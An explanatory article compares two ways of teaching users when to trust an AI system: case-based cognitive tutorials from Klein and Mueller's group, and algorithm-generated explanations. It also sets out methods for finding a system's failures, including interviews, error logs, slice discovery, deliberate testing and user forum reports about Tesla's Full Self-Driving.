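# Teaching users the limits of an AI system: cognitive tutorials, experiential learning and computed explanations

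## What users of an AI system need to know, and two ways to tell them

People who work with an AI system usually have to judge its output before they act on it, so they need some idea of what the system does well and where it goes wrong. They can learn this in two main ways. An algorithm can generate an explanation of a single output, or of the whole model, for the software to display. Most "explainable AI" research takes this approach. Alternatively, people who know the system can write training for its users. The psychologists Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, with a small group of colleagues, have argued for training and developed a format for it called the cognitive tutorial.

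In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who uses an AI system to search a huge store of video and other media for events worth reporting. The system classifies the material and recommends items, such as a clip it labels as two trucks at a loading site. The analyst then has to decide whether to report the clip, look into it further or drop it. Such systems often raise false alarms. They also suffer from concept drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the data they learned from.

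Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The analyst may instead follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and put a false alarm into the report, or reject correct advice (under-reliance) and leave a real event unreported.

An analyst needs more than a general attitude of trust or wariness towards the system. Suppose the system is right about 90 of every 100 clips it recommends. An analyst who accepts them all makes ten mistakes. One who grows suspicious and rejects ten at random will on average catch one false alarm, miss the other nine and throw out nine good recommendations, which makes eighteen mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, rejecting a clip makes sense only when the system is more likely wrong than right about it, so the analyst has to know which clips to doubt. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*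 (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts justified mistrust, as well as justified trust, among the good outcomes of an explanation.

The analyst's beliefs about the system form a mental model. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter in a guide for designers, defines the term as a person's understanding of how something works and how their own actions affect it. A mental model of an AI system includes beliefs about what the system can do and when it fails, and some of those beliefs may be false. A good mental model also lets a person predict what will happen. Linja's (2023) dissertation *Explicit Rule Learning*, which Mueller supervised, describes experts as able to change features of a situation in their heads and work out what would follow. An analyst with that ability might look at a clip shot at dusk and expect a bad label before seeing the label.

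*Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Klein's training company ShadowBox, sorts such beliefs into a two-by-two grid called the Mental Model Matrix. The cells cover how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work, and how the user gets confused. The last is easy to forget because it concerns the user and would stay the same with a slightly better model.

### Explanations that an algorithm generates

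A computed explanation is an account of a model or one of its outputs, generated by an algorithm. Often the algorithm runs after the model has produced an output and identifies the factors that contributed to it. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper about a toolkit of such methods, divides them into local methods, which explain the output for a single case, and global methods, which explain the whole model. It also separates methods that use features of the input from methods that use examples. The truck clip, with made-up numbers, can illustrate the main kinds.

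Feature attribution gives each feature of the input a weight for how far it pushed the output up or down. For the clip the list might be: people walking between the vehicles, +0.3; an open tailgate, +0.2; poor light, −0.1. One well-known method, LIME, obtains such weights without any access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original:

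f(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here f(x) is the model's score, each x marks whether a feature is present, and the w's are the weights the user sees. The sum only has to fit inputs close to this clip, so the weights may not describe how the model scores the next one. They may not explain much about this clip either. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) remark in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* that a table of feature weights does little by itself to help someone understand an object recognition system, though it can become useful alongside examples of the system's successes and failures.

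A heat map applies the same idea to the regions of an image. Mueller and colleagues describe one way to make it, which is to cover part of the image, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. If the score for "loading" drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when a gray square covers the tailgate, and hardly moves when the square covers the road, the software colors the tailgate red and leaves the road blue. This can expose a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* gives the example of a tumor classifier that depends on a bit of text at the border of the image, which highlighting might reveal. According to the same paper, highlighting helps mainly developers and is often not informative enough for subject experts or end users. That seems true for the analyst as well, who can tell from a red tailgate that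 the model used the tailgate, but not how often tailgates mislead it.

Other methods retrieve similar examples. The analyst would see the truck clip alongside a few archived clips that the model treats as similar, with their labels. Mueller and colleagues warn that random examples may not help at all, because the user needs examples that illustrate a category or the boundary between two categories.

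A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, the system would have labeled the clip as a parked vehicle if there had been only one truck in the frame. Mueller and colleagues liken such a contrast to a small scientific experiment, in which someone changes one thing and attributes the difference in the result to that change. Of the local explanations, counterfactuals come closest to showing users a boundary condition, a circumstance beyond which a system's performance drops. However, a counterfactual shows only where the model's answer changes, and the answer may be correct on both sides of that change or on neither.

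Finally, an algorithm can summarize the whole model, for example as a short decision tree or a list of rules. One rule might be "If two vehicles stand close together and people pass between them, label the clip as loading." Such a summary is global, but it has to leave things out to be readable. According to Hoffman and colleagues, only something as complex as the system itself could model it fully, so any interpretation is bound to be reductive. The omissions may well include the unusual cases in which the analyst most needs help.

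Local and global explanations overlap, and Hoffman and colleagues call the division between them convenient but "seductive". When people explain a complex system to each other, they normally use instances, and an account of why the system did one particular thing gives hints about how it works in general. Mueller and colleagues found little research comparing the two kinds, so it is unclear which helps users more. They cite one study, by Lamia Alam in 2020, in which local justifications raised people's immediate satisfaction with decisions while global explanations affected their final judgments of understanding. Both results are based on users' impressions of the system and don't show whether users followed it at the right moments.

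### Training that people write

A cognitive tutorial is training that uses cases to teach a system's strengths, boundary conditions and typical failures. Trainers or researchers who have studied the system and its users write the tutorial, whereas an algorithm generates a computed explanation. ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021), which introduces a set of tools for people who work with AI, describes an "up-front tutorial". Users go through it before they first work with the system, so it is a form of onboarding. They see computed explanations of single outputs during the work.

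The two differ most in what they cover. A lesson for the analyst might start with the fact that the system mistakes long shadows for a second vehicle. It would show two or three clips where that happened and one where the shadows caused no error, then suggest checking the time of day before accepting a label. A heat map could highlight the shadow in a single clip, but the analyst would still have to find out which labels were wrong and notice the pattern across clips.

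ShadowBox gives the tutorial two objectives. The first is to find where a user's mental model differs from what the system does. The second is to teach quickly what users otherwise learn slowly as they become experts: how to operate the system well, its boundary conditions, experts' workarounds, and the errors a newcomer is likely to meet. The company's example is machine translation, where many users can operate the software but know little about why and how it makes mistakes.

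Linja classes cognitive tutorials as global explanations because they aim at an understanding of the whole system. Their material is largely local, though. Mueller and colleagues say this sort of training maps onto global explanation but relies on cases and explanations of particular situations. Tutorials and computed explanations can also be used together. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) say in *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a tutorial can "augment or replace" explanations from algorithms, and a lesson could easily include a heat map.

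Cognitive tutorials are easily confused with "cognitive tutors", which are educational programs that teach a school subject. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive tutor*, that term now usually refers to a Carnegie Learning product for high school mathematics, which builds on John Anderson's ACT-R theory of human cognition. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) describes how such programs often choose problems to suit the student, offer hints on request and mark answers immediately. A cognitive tutorial teaches users about an AI system and may not use any intelligent software to do so. Some of it could be done on paper.

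A cognitive tutorial also differs from documentation, though not sharply, since ShadowBox places it between an instruction manual and a training module. Linja describes the typical help manual as a just-in-time tool that users search by keyword when they have a problem. That works badly for failures the user hasn't noticed. An analyst who doesn't know that shadows cause trouble has no reason to look up "shadows". In Linja's own version of the tutorial, the trainee reads a rule about the system's behavior, predicts the output for new inputs and gets feedback after each answer. A model card, the short document developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and known limitations, may contain many of the same facts as a tutorial. But its reader is often an engineer choosing a model, and it gives no practice in telling good outputs from bad ones.

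### Klein, Mueller and the DARPA program

Klein studies how experienced people make decisions in natural settings such as firefighting. A profile by the software company Lucidea credits Klein with the recognition-primed decision model, in which experts recognize a situation as a familiar type and act on that recognition, and with several methods for drawing out the tacit knowledge behind such decisions. Mueller is a cognitive scientist at Michigan Technological University. Their group describes its background as human factors psychology and cognitive systems engineering. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering study how people and machines do mental work together, such as noticing a problem, diagnosing it and replanning, and try to design tools and training around that work.

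In a 2011 article on intelligent software tools, before the current wave of AI, Klein and Mueller argued that users should experience a tool for themselves, watch it succeed and fail, and learn its boundary conditions. Their format for this was the Experiential User Guide, a forerunner of the cognitive tutorial.

An explainable AI program run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, gave researchers the opportunity to apply these ideas to machine learning. DARPA planned the program in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The agency wanted to include psychology from early on. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, lists a psychological model of explanation as a separate technical area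 alongside explainable learning systems. Eleven teams developed the systems, and the psychological work went to a team under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and William Clancey.

DARPA wanted AI systems to explain much more than single outputs. Gunning and Aha report that the agency defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a later set of slides by Gunning (2017), describes a user who wants to know why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. A cognitive tutorial could answer most of these questions, but DARPA's program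 expected the system itself to answer them.

The psychology team played a supporting role, reviewing the literature on explanation and developing measures of users' mental models and trust. It also helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, prepare a framework for testing the other teams' systems. The team held that users must explore a system's performance, especially in boundary cases, before they can judge well when to doubt it. XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning* lists the methods the team contributed to the program's public toolkit, including one for creating cognitive tutorials, with an authoring guide. Gunning and Aha name four conditions for the first round of evaluations, none of which replaced the computed explanation with training: the system with its explanations, the system without them, the system with partial explanations,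 and a conventional system that could not produce explanations.

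## Deciding whether to train users or to compute explanations

Klein and Mueller's 2011 article was *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools*, and Mueller and colleagues carried its case for training over to machine learning. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. To rely on a system appropriately, users need to know when it fails.
2. Explanations of single outputs rarely tell them.
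3. A system cannot reliably report limits that it does not represent.
4. People can learn a system's limits from cases.
5. So people who know the system should teach its limits through cases, whether or not the software also computes explanations.

Mueller and colleagues leave the claim about unrepresented limits implicit, but the argument depends on it. Without it, a developer could reply that the system should just announce its own weaknesses.

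### Do users need to know when a system fails?

A field study of eight panel operators in the petrochemical industry offers some support. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, the study led Klein and two colleagues to expand their definition of a mental model to include how a system fails and how to work around those failures. The study is small, though, and it shows only that skilled people have such knowledge and doesn't measure how much it improves their decisions.

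A defender of computed explanations can agree that users need to know about failures but argue that they need this knowledge when they make a decision. By then, they may have half forgotten a lesson from three weeks ago, while an explanation appears next to the output. Mueller and colleagues agree that timing matters, citing Alam's finding that explanations in a simulated diagnosis system affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

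However, the critical points are hard for an algorithm to identify. Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users ask for explanations, which people tend to do when something surprises them. That works for bizarre errors, but users are unlikely to ask about a wrong label that looks plausible, because it doesn't surprise them.

The premise also omits users' need to know their own limits. Suppose the system labels 60% of dusk clips correctly and the analyst alone labels 55% correctly. If the analyst learns that the system is weak at dusk and relies on their own judgment instead, the results will get worse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a tutorial aimed at this problem. People attempted logical reasoning tasks, then saw which ones they had got wrong, with reasons for the right answer and against their own.

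### Do explanations of single outputs reveal failures?

Mueller and colleagues describe a "Self-Explanation Scorecard" that ranks eight levels of support for users trying to work out a system for themselves. The lowest level is no explanation. Heat maps and other displays of features come just above it, followed by examples of successes. Examples of failures are at level six, and diagnoses of failures are at the top. The ranking is their judgment, and they don't claim that a higher level always works better. The scorecard also doesn't require a person to write the material. Software could display past failures as easily as heat maps, so the scorecard supports teaching failures more directly than it supports tutorials.

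*Incremental XAI* (2024) argues that techniques for making explanations easier to read usually optimize one explanation at a time and neglect people's ability to build knowledge over many of them.

A computed explanation can expose an individual error, as with the tumor classifier that relied on text at the border of the image. It also covers cases that nobody foresaw. If a new truck model appears in March and confuses the system, a tutorial written in January won't include it, but the software will still produce a heat map for every clip. Each additional heat map costs almost nothing to generate.

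Computed explanations take time to read. At ten seconds each, explanations for 200 clips a day take an analyst about 33 minutes. Users also have to know what the model should have relied on. That is easy for the tumor image, since no doctor thinks that lettering is a sign of cancer, but much harder for a red tailgate. Users must also look at the explanations, and *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), a later paper from the same group, warns developers not to assume that people will engage with them. It cites a study of nutrition judgments in which people made better decisions when the software showed them an explanation but hid its recommendation. The software in that study still computed the explanations, so some of the trouble with computed explanations may come from how developers present them.

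### Can a system report its own limits?

A typical explanation of a single output depends on two things, the model f and the input x:

E = e(f, x)

Whether the output is correct also depends on the right answer, y, which the algorithm doesn't have. If two clips look identical but one shows a real delivery and the other a staged exercise, the system gives both the same label and the same explanation, and the label is wrong for one of them. In less extreme cases the explanations may differ, but they help only if the difference correlates with whether the label is wrong.

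Confidence scores have a similar weakness. If a classifier must divide its score among only the labels "loading", "parked" and "passing", it will give a clip of two trucks after a collision one of those labels, possibly with a high score. Its output may not show that a label for collisions is missing.

Given a set of correctly labeled clips, the software can compute error rates for different conditions and warn the analyst that it gets three in ten dusk clips wrong. Algorithms can also help to describe boundaries. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) looks at explanations, written by large language models, of pairs of similar inputs on either side of a point where a program's behavior changes. Engineers who saw them wanted more pairs close to the first one, and thought the explanations could be useful for learning and documentation. As with counterfactuals, though, someone still has to say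 which side of the boundary the program gets wrong.

The premise seems right about explanations that an algorithm computes from the model and the input alone, but too strong as a claim about software in general. Someone has to supply the right answers and decide which conditions to compare. Tutorial writers need the same evidence, and they can't teach a failure that nobody has noticed either.

### Do people learn limits from cases, or from knowing how the system works?

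Linja reports mixed results from teaching users about AI systems through examples alone. Learners have to discover for themselves which features matter and how much. They see no pattern if there are too few examples and confuse the patterns if there are too many. When a learner draws the wrong conclusion from a long series of examples, the trainer also has trouble telling where the mistake came from. Linja's tutorial therefore starts with a rule and uses examples only to support it, including some where the rule doesn't apply. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* adds that contrasts may help only people who already know how the system normally behaves, which is a reason to show successes before failures.

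Another objection is that users who understand how a system works internally could infer its limits without working through cases. The classic evidence on this kind of knowledge comes from *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal version 1984). Kieras and Bovair had 40 people learn ten procedures for making a light flash on a control panel with a few switches, buttons and lights. Two procedures were for normal conditions and eight were for malfunctions. Half of the people learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a story taken from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a starship's phasers. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the user chose which accumulator fed the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the material before learning the same procedures.

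Knowing the mechanism helped a good deal. The group that knew it took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, 28% less than the rote group's 270. Across three later tests, the last after a week, they used a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. Only a quarter of the trials allowed a shortcut, and they found one on 10% of all trials, compared with 2% for the rote group.

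In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, those who knew the mechanism needed about 9 actions per malfunction, and those who didn't needed about 23. By the third run, trial and error had brought the second group down to about 8.

Knowing the mechanism helped less with some malfunctions. In one, the phasers themselves were dead. Anyone who understood the diagram could infer this because the main accumulator's light was on but nothing fired, so there was no point in trying the second accumulator. Most people tried it anyway. After a week, only 11% of the mechanism group handled this case correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. The mechanism group made fewer errors overall, but in 28% of its errors people gave up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly believed the device couldn't work,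 compared with 5% of the rote group's errors. This looks a lot like under-reliance. People also couldn't tell from the diagram whether the second accumulator was working. It had no indicator light, so they could only find out by trying it.

In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that knowledge of a device helps when people can use it to infer the exact steps they need. Knowing the device's overall function or general principles didn't matter. If that carries over to AI, telling the analyst that the system is a deep neural network won't help. Telling them that it judges each frame separately, if that is true, could help a lot, because they can infer that the system will confuse loading with unloading even if no lesson includes such a case.

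The result from the panel may not carry over to a learned model, since the panel had only a handful of parts and a learned model has nothing as simple as the panel's diagram. The closest evidence here is from *Tell me more?*, in which people who received an account of a music recommender's structure quickly formed sound mental models of its reasoning. Those whose mental models improved most got better results from the recommender. Quick or keen learners might have done well at both, so this is at best suggestive evidence that understanding the recommender helped. Still, it seems a mistake to leave the mechanism out of a tutorial altogether.

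### A decision procedure

Mueller and colleagues advise developers to build "explanatory systems, not explanations", and to combine computed explanations with instructions, tutorial activities and comparisons. That is sensible if a team can afford all of them. A team that has to choose can work through five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can users check each output cheaply? | Have them check, and change the software to make checking faster | Go on |
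| Do failures follow a pattern? | Go on | Compute explanations if users can judge them; otherwise improve the system or add a second check |
| Can users recognize the pattern as they work? | Go on | Change the software so that it flags those cases |
| Will they use the system often enough to repay training? | Go on | Compute explanations, with a short warning about the worst failure |
| Will the system stay stable for that long? | Train, and add computed explanations if they show signs of the failure | Compute explanations, or help users test the system themselves |

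Checking comes first because it can make the other questions unnecessary. If a check costs c, the chance of an error is p, and an uncaught error costs L, then checking every output pays when

c < p × L

This assumes that the check catches every error. With an error rate of 10% and 30 minutes lost per false alarm, a check saves time on average only if it takes less than three minutes. A computed explanation can still be useful if it shortens the check, for instance by taking the analyst straight to the frame that produced the label.

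When users can't check every output, knowing where errors are concentrated helps them choose which ones to check. Suppose 20 of every 100 clips come from dusk, and the system is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the other 80. That makes ten errors, six of them at dusk. An analyst who checks only the dusk clips finds six errors with 20 checks, where 20 random checks would find two on average. The analyst shouldn't reject the system's answers on dusk clips outright, since most of them are right. If the error rate is the same in every known condition, users can learn little from a tutorial except that rate.

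Sometimes software can recognize the pattern more easily than people can. If every clip has a time stamp, developers can have the system flag dusk clips or send them to a second analyst, so users don't need training about dusk. Training makes more sense for patterns that users can see and software can't easily detect. For example, the system might mistake a shift change at a depot for loading, but an analyst who knows the site would know when the shifts change.

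Whether training saves more time than it takes can partly be calculated. Kieras and Bovair's learners spent 1,141 seconds on the device's mechanism and saved about 760 seconds while learning the ten procedures, a net loss of 381 seconds. They then operated the device about 3.2 seconds faster each time, so they would have needed roughly 120 more operations to recover the lost time, ignoring the value of fewer errors. For the analyst, a one-hour tutorial that prevents one 20-minute mistake in every 100 clips saves as much time as it takes after 300 clips, not counting the time spent writing it.

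*Beyond Algorithms*, by Mamun, Novak and Salwei, extends cognitive tutorials from clinicians to patients and caregivers, but a patient may come across an AI recommendation only once. The paper also cites evidence that patients prefer explanations in conversation, which may suit a single encounter better than a tutorial would.

Only uses before the next major change to the system should count toward a tutorial's benefit. If developers retrain the model every month and an analyst sees 200 clips a month, a tutorial that takes 300 clips to break even never will, and it may leave the analyst suspicious of clips that the new version handles well. Training is even harder when an assistant keeps learning from its own user, because no trainer can know what that user's copy gets wrong. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes* treats this as a software testing problem and gives users a systematic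 way to test their own assistant. By one measure, the method made users ten times as efficient at assessing their assistant.

Training and computed explanations should be combined when users need practice reading the explanations. *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (2020) proposes "model-driven tutorials" for this, arguing that people have little intuition for using explanations when a model has found patterns they don't know about. A tutorial might show the analyst what a heat map looks like when the system has mistaken a shadow for a truck, so that they can spot the same sign at work. This works only if the heat maps look different when the system is wrong, which developers can check on labeled clips before writing the tutorial.

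## Finding the strengths, boundaries and failures to teach

Anyone writing a cognitive tutorial first has to find out what the system does well, where its performance drops and what its errors look like. They can interview people who know the system, go through logs of its errors, test it deliberately and collect users' reports. Interviews are a sensible place to start because they take fairly little effort and can suggest what to look for in the logs.

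Suppose a hospital has an AI aid that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine, and someone has to write a tutorial for the doctors who will use it.

### What to look for

The writer can use the Mental Model Matrix as a rough checklist. Joseph Borders, Klein and Ron Besuijen developed it from their study of petrochemical panel operators. The version in ShadowBox's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Quotient* has rows for the system and the user, and columns for capabilities and limitations.

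The cell for the system's capabilities is "how the system works". For the X-ray aid, an entry might be that it processes one image at a time and has no access to earlier scans. A doctor can infer from this that the aid may mistake an old scar for something new.

Each entry under "How the system fails" should describe a limitation by giving the circumstances and the typical error, such as "on images from portable scanners, it often takes a tube for a sign of disease". A doctor can't act on an entry like "accuracy varies".

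The part called "how to make the system work" covers the user's capabilities. ShadowBox Training called this part "workarounds" in its account of the petrochemical study. For instance, a doctor might have learned that the aid does better after someone crops the lettering off the edge of the image.

The last cell, "how the user gets confused", is for the user's limitations. A doctor may think that "routine" means healthy, when it only means that the image can wait. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) cites a real case. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. In one study, it guided decisions about primary therapy instead, which led to inadequate recommendations. The tool may have worked well for its intended patients.

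The matrix does not include how often a failure happens or whether the user would do better than the system. Both matter a great deal when choosing what to teach.

Researchers can also ask users what they want to know. For *Hello AI*, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction, and asked for general facts at the start: the system's known strengths and limitations, its subjective point of view, and what its developers had designed it to optimize. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, where it helps to know the colleague's standards.

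The design objective helps users interpret a system's output, but it is easy to leave out because it is neither a strength nor a failure. If the X-ray aid's developers tuned it to miss as few urgent cases as possible, it will probably mark many routine images as urgent. A doctor who knows this can rely more on a "routine" label than on an "urgent" one.

The clinicians in Mingels and colleagues' study, eight doctors in the Netherlands, mostly wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They also wanted to know whom the developers had left out. One gave pregnancy and a high body mass index as examples of exclusions that doctors forget in practice. Neither study tested whether giving clinicians this information improves their decisions. Mingels and colleagues also point out that many of the clinicians didn't know enough about AI to say fully what they needed,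 which is why the study also included eight AI experts.

### Interviews with developers and experienced users

Developers can describe the training data, the design objective and their own test results, much of which users could never work out themselves. They know less about how people will use the system. The AI experts in Mingels and colleagues' study said that someone without much clinical background struggles to judge which limitations are critical. They also found that developers often fill in the "limitations" sections of existing documents too vaguely. Linja adds that a company has little commercial interest in advertising what its product can't do.

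Developers might identify more limitations through a pre-mortem than by answering a direct question about them. Klein (2020) lists this method in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, in which a team imagines at the start of a project that it has failed spectacularly and works backwards to the possible causes. The X-ray team could imagine that the aid has marked a collapsed lung as routine and list how that could have happened. Klein describes the pre-mortem as a tool for managing projects, but it also seems well suited to finding an AI system's limitations.

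For experienced users, Klein's list includes the Critical Decision Method, in which the interviewer takes an expert back through one unusual incident several times, asking what the expert noticed and what each judgment was based on. Another method, the Knowledge Audit, uses questions about the kinds of knowledge that typically distinguish experts. Asking a doctor about the last time they overruled the aid will probably produce a usable case, along with the cue that made the doctor suspicious, while asking about the aid's weaknesses may produce only a general complaint.

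It also matters who is asked about the aid's errors. In an interview with Farnam Street, Klein said that experts are highly aware of mistakes, while many people get stuck at a middling level because they want to move on and forget theirs. Someone who has used the aid for years may therefore have little to report.

Experts know only about the errors that were discovered. If the aid marks a serious case as routine, the doctor agrees, and the patient goes to another hospital, nobody will mention the case in an interview. Experts may also know that the aid fails on certain images but be wrong about why.

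The writer should pass some of what they learn back to the developers. Cai, Winter and colleagues, in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, report that writing training materials for a prostate cancer aid changed the development team's understanding of what users needed. If a fault is easy to fix, it's better to fix it than to teach users about it.

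### Error logs and slice discovery

Interviews rarely give reliable error rates. For those, the writer needs a log that contains the system's successes as well as its errors, with the right answer and the circumstances of each case. Suppose the hospital has such a log for 1,000 X-rays:

| Scanner | Cases | Aid correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Portable | 200 | 140 | 70% |
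| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The difference between the scanners is far too large to be chance, but accuracy is harder to estimate for smaller groups. If the aid is right on 14 of 20 images from one ward, its true accuracy there could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so a tutorial shouldn't warn doctors about that ward yet.

A log can also be biased or incomplete. If the hospital checks the aid's answer only when the aid marks an image urgent, the log will contain many false alarms and almost no missed emergencies. If nobody recorded the type of scanner, the writer can't compare scanners and has to look for patterns in the images.

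Slice discovery algorithms are meant to help with this. They take a trained model and a set of inputs with known right answers, and return groups of inputs, called slices. Ideally, the model does badly on each slice and a person can see what the inputs in it have in common. Nobody has to name the possible conditions in advance, so the algorithm may find one that no one had thought of.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two such algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both first turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar images close together. They then cluster the images, taking into account which ones the model got wrong. A person looks at a cluster and describes it in words, for example "stop signs in snow". The description is a hypothesis about where the model fails, and its correctness depends on this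 difference:

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on everything that fits the description

Johnson and colleagues counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. "Portable scanners" would just pass, since its gap is 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points.

In the study, 15 computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 photos and wrote down a hypothesis for each slice about where an object detection model was failing. The objects were airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Some slices were random samples of the model's errors, to imitate reading through an unsorted log. The researchers then looked for other photos that fitted each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

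With the random errors, 35% of the hypotheses were correct. The figure was 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino, though only Domino's improvement was statistically significant. Reading an unsorted error log therefore seems to be a poor way to find boundary conditions, and a good algorithm can help a lot. But even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and a tutorial that included them would have taught users something false.

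People also couldn't tell whether a hypothesis was correct by how well it fitted the slice. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. This is a problem for earlier evaluations, many of which judged an algorithm by whether people could describe its slices and never checked whether the descriptions were true.

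In the X-ray log, for example, the aid made 40 errors on images from fixed scanners. An algorithm that looks for errors could return 20 of them as a slice, and a doctor could correctly observe that every image in it came from a fixed scanner. But the doctor would be wrong to conclude that the aid is bad at fixed-scanner images, because the slice leaves out the 760 it got right.

Different people also saw different things in the same slice. Three participants looked at each slice. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza, and all three disagreed on 30%.

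The participants were students looking at everyday photos, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better. Still, a writer should treat any pattern found in a log as a guess until someone has checked it on new cases, including cases where the system was right. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that search for counterexamples to the user's hypothesis.

### Deliberate testing

A log can show that the aid does worse on images from portable scanners without showing why. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so the errors might come from the machine, the patient's position or tubes in the chest. The lesson for doctors depends on the cause. If tubes cause the errors, doctors should watch for them on images from fixed scanners too.

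Testers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Mamun (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, describes a test set built this way for an image classifier. It shows each of various hand tools in ten conditions, such as inside a leafy frame or as a sketch. A browser displays every image with the classifier's labels, its confidence in each label and whether the label is right. Anyone can then see, for example, whether a classifier that recognizes a flashlight in a photo also recognizes it in a sketch.

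Deliberate tests can cover rare conditions that might take years to appear in a log, but they cover only the conditions somebody thought of, and they don't show how common those conditions are in users' work. If a test includes ten conditions equally often, the average result is little use to someone who meets one of them every day and the rest never.

### Users' own reports

Users of a widely sold product run into conditions that no test team would think of, and many post about them online. In *When Self-Driving Fails*, Linja, Mamun and Mueller (2022) studied social media posts about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while a human supervises. The posts came from the first six weeks of FSD's wider test release, which began in October 2021.

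Linja's dissertation reports that the researchers broke the posts into 273 statements, each about one event, and that two people sorted them by theme. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both put 71 statements under unexpected lane use, such as going straight ahead from a turn lane, and 43 under unexpected stopping or slowing, which includes "phantom braking" (braking for no apparent reason). The next most common themes were jerky rides, with 22 statements, and timid approaches, such as hesitating at a four-way stop, with 20. Only 4 concerned wrong maps and 2 concerned U-turns.

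These posts can fill several cells of the matrix at once. Drivers reported that the car tended to drive down the middle of residential roads without painted lanes. Linja suggests that the software may treat the curbs as the edges of its lane. Drivers can work around this by taking over and moving right when another car approaches.

The counts are not failure rates, because nobody knows how often the cars handled the same situations well. Cars have to keep to a lane on every trip but seldom make a U-turn, so a U-turn could be the riskier maneuver even though it had 2 reports and lane keeping had 71. Linja recognized this problem but found no practical way to measure the true rates, so the training materials rated each problem with a green, yellow or red traffic light. That was a reasonable compromise, but the light combined how likely a problem was with how dangerous it was, so a driver can't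 tell a frequent minor problem from a rare dangerous one. Linja could be much more exact about a classifier of handwritten digits, which read 78 of 100 unclosed zeros as sixes.

Linja describes the drivers as impartial because they don't answer to the manufacturer. *The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings* (2023) likewise argues that forums may offer some of the best training because the vendor doesn't control them. This independence is an advantage, but "impartial" seems too strong. People who volunteer to test new software may be unusually keen on it, and anyone is more likely to post about a frightening drive than an uneventful one.

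The most dramatic reports also spread most widely. In February 2026, a Tesla owner posted a video of a car that, according to the owner, had tried to drive into a lake. Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026) reported more than 1.2 million views, but the video is evidence of only one event. The article also gave the exact software version, which is useful because an update may remove the fault.

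Public incident records have a different bias, towards whatever draws the attention of journalists and officials. OECD's *Tesla FSD Under Scrutiny* (2026) covers crashes, illegal activation of the software in Korea, and misleading promotion to drivers with impaired vision. The last two belong in the user's row of the matrix, and a log of driving errors would miss them. Reports like these are best used as leads for further investigation. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cited articles from *MotorTrend*, *Business Insider* and *Forbes* among its grounds for opening an investigation into FSD in 2025.

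### Users who explain a system to one another

Forum posts are scattered, and most of what users work out for themselves never reaches anyone else. Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Collaborative Explainable AI*, propose a website where users of an AI system can pool what they have learned, much as programmers do on StackExchange. In the version described in Mamun's thesis, a user picks one or more topics based on common questions about AI systems, then posts an observation with keywords and references. Others can comment on the post and refine it.

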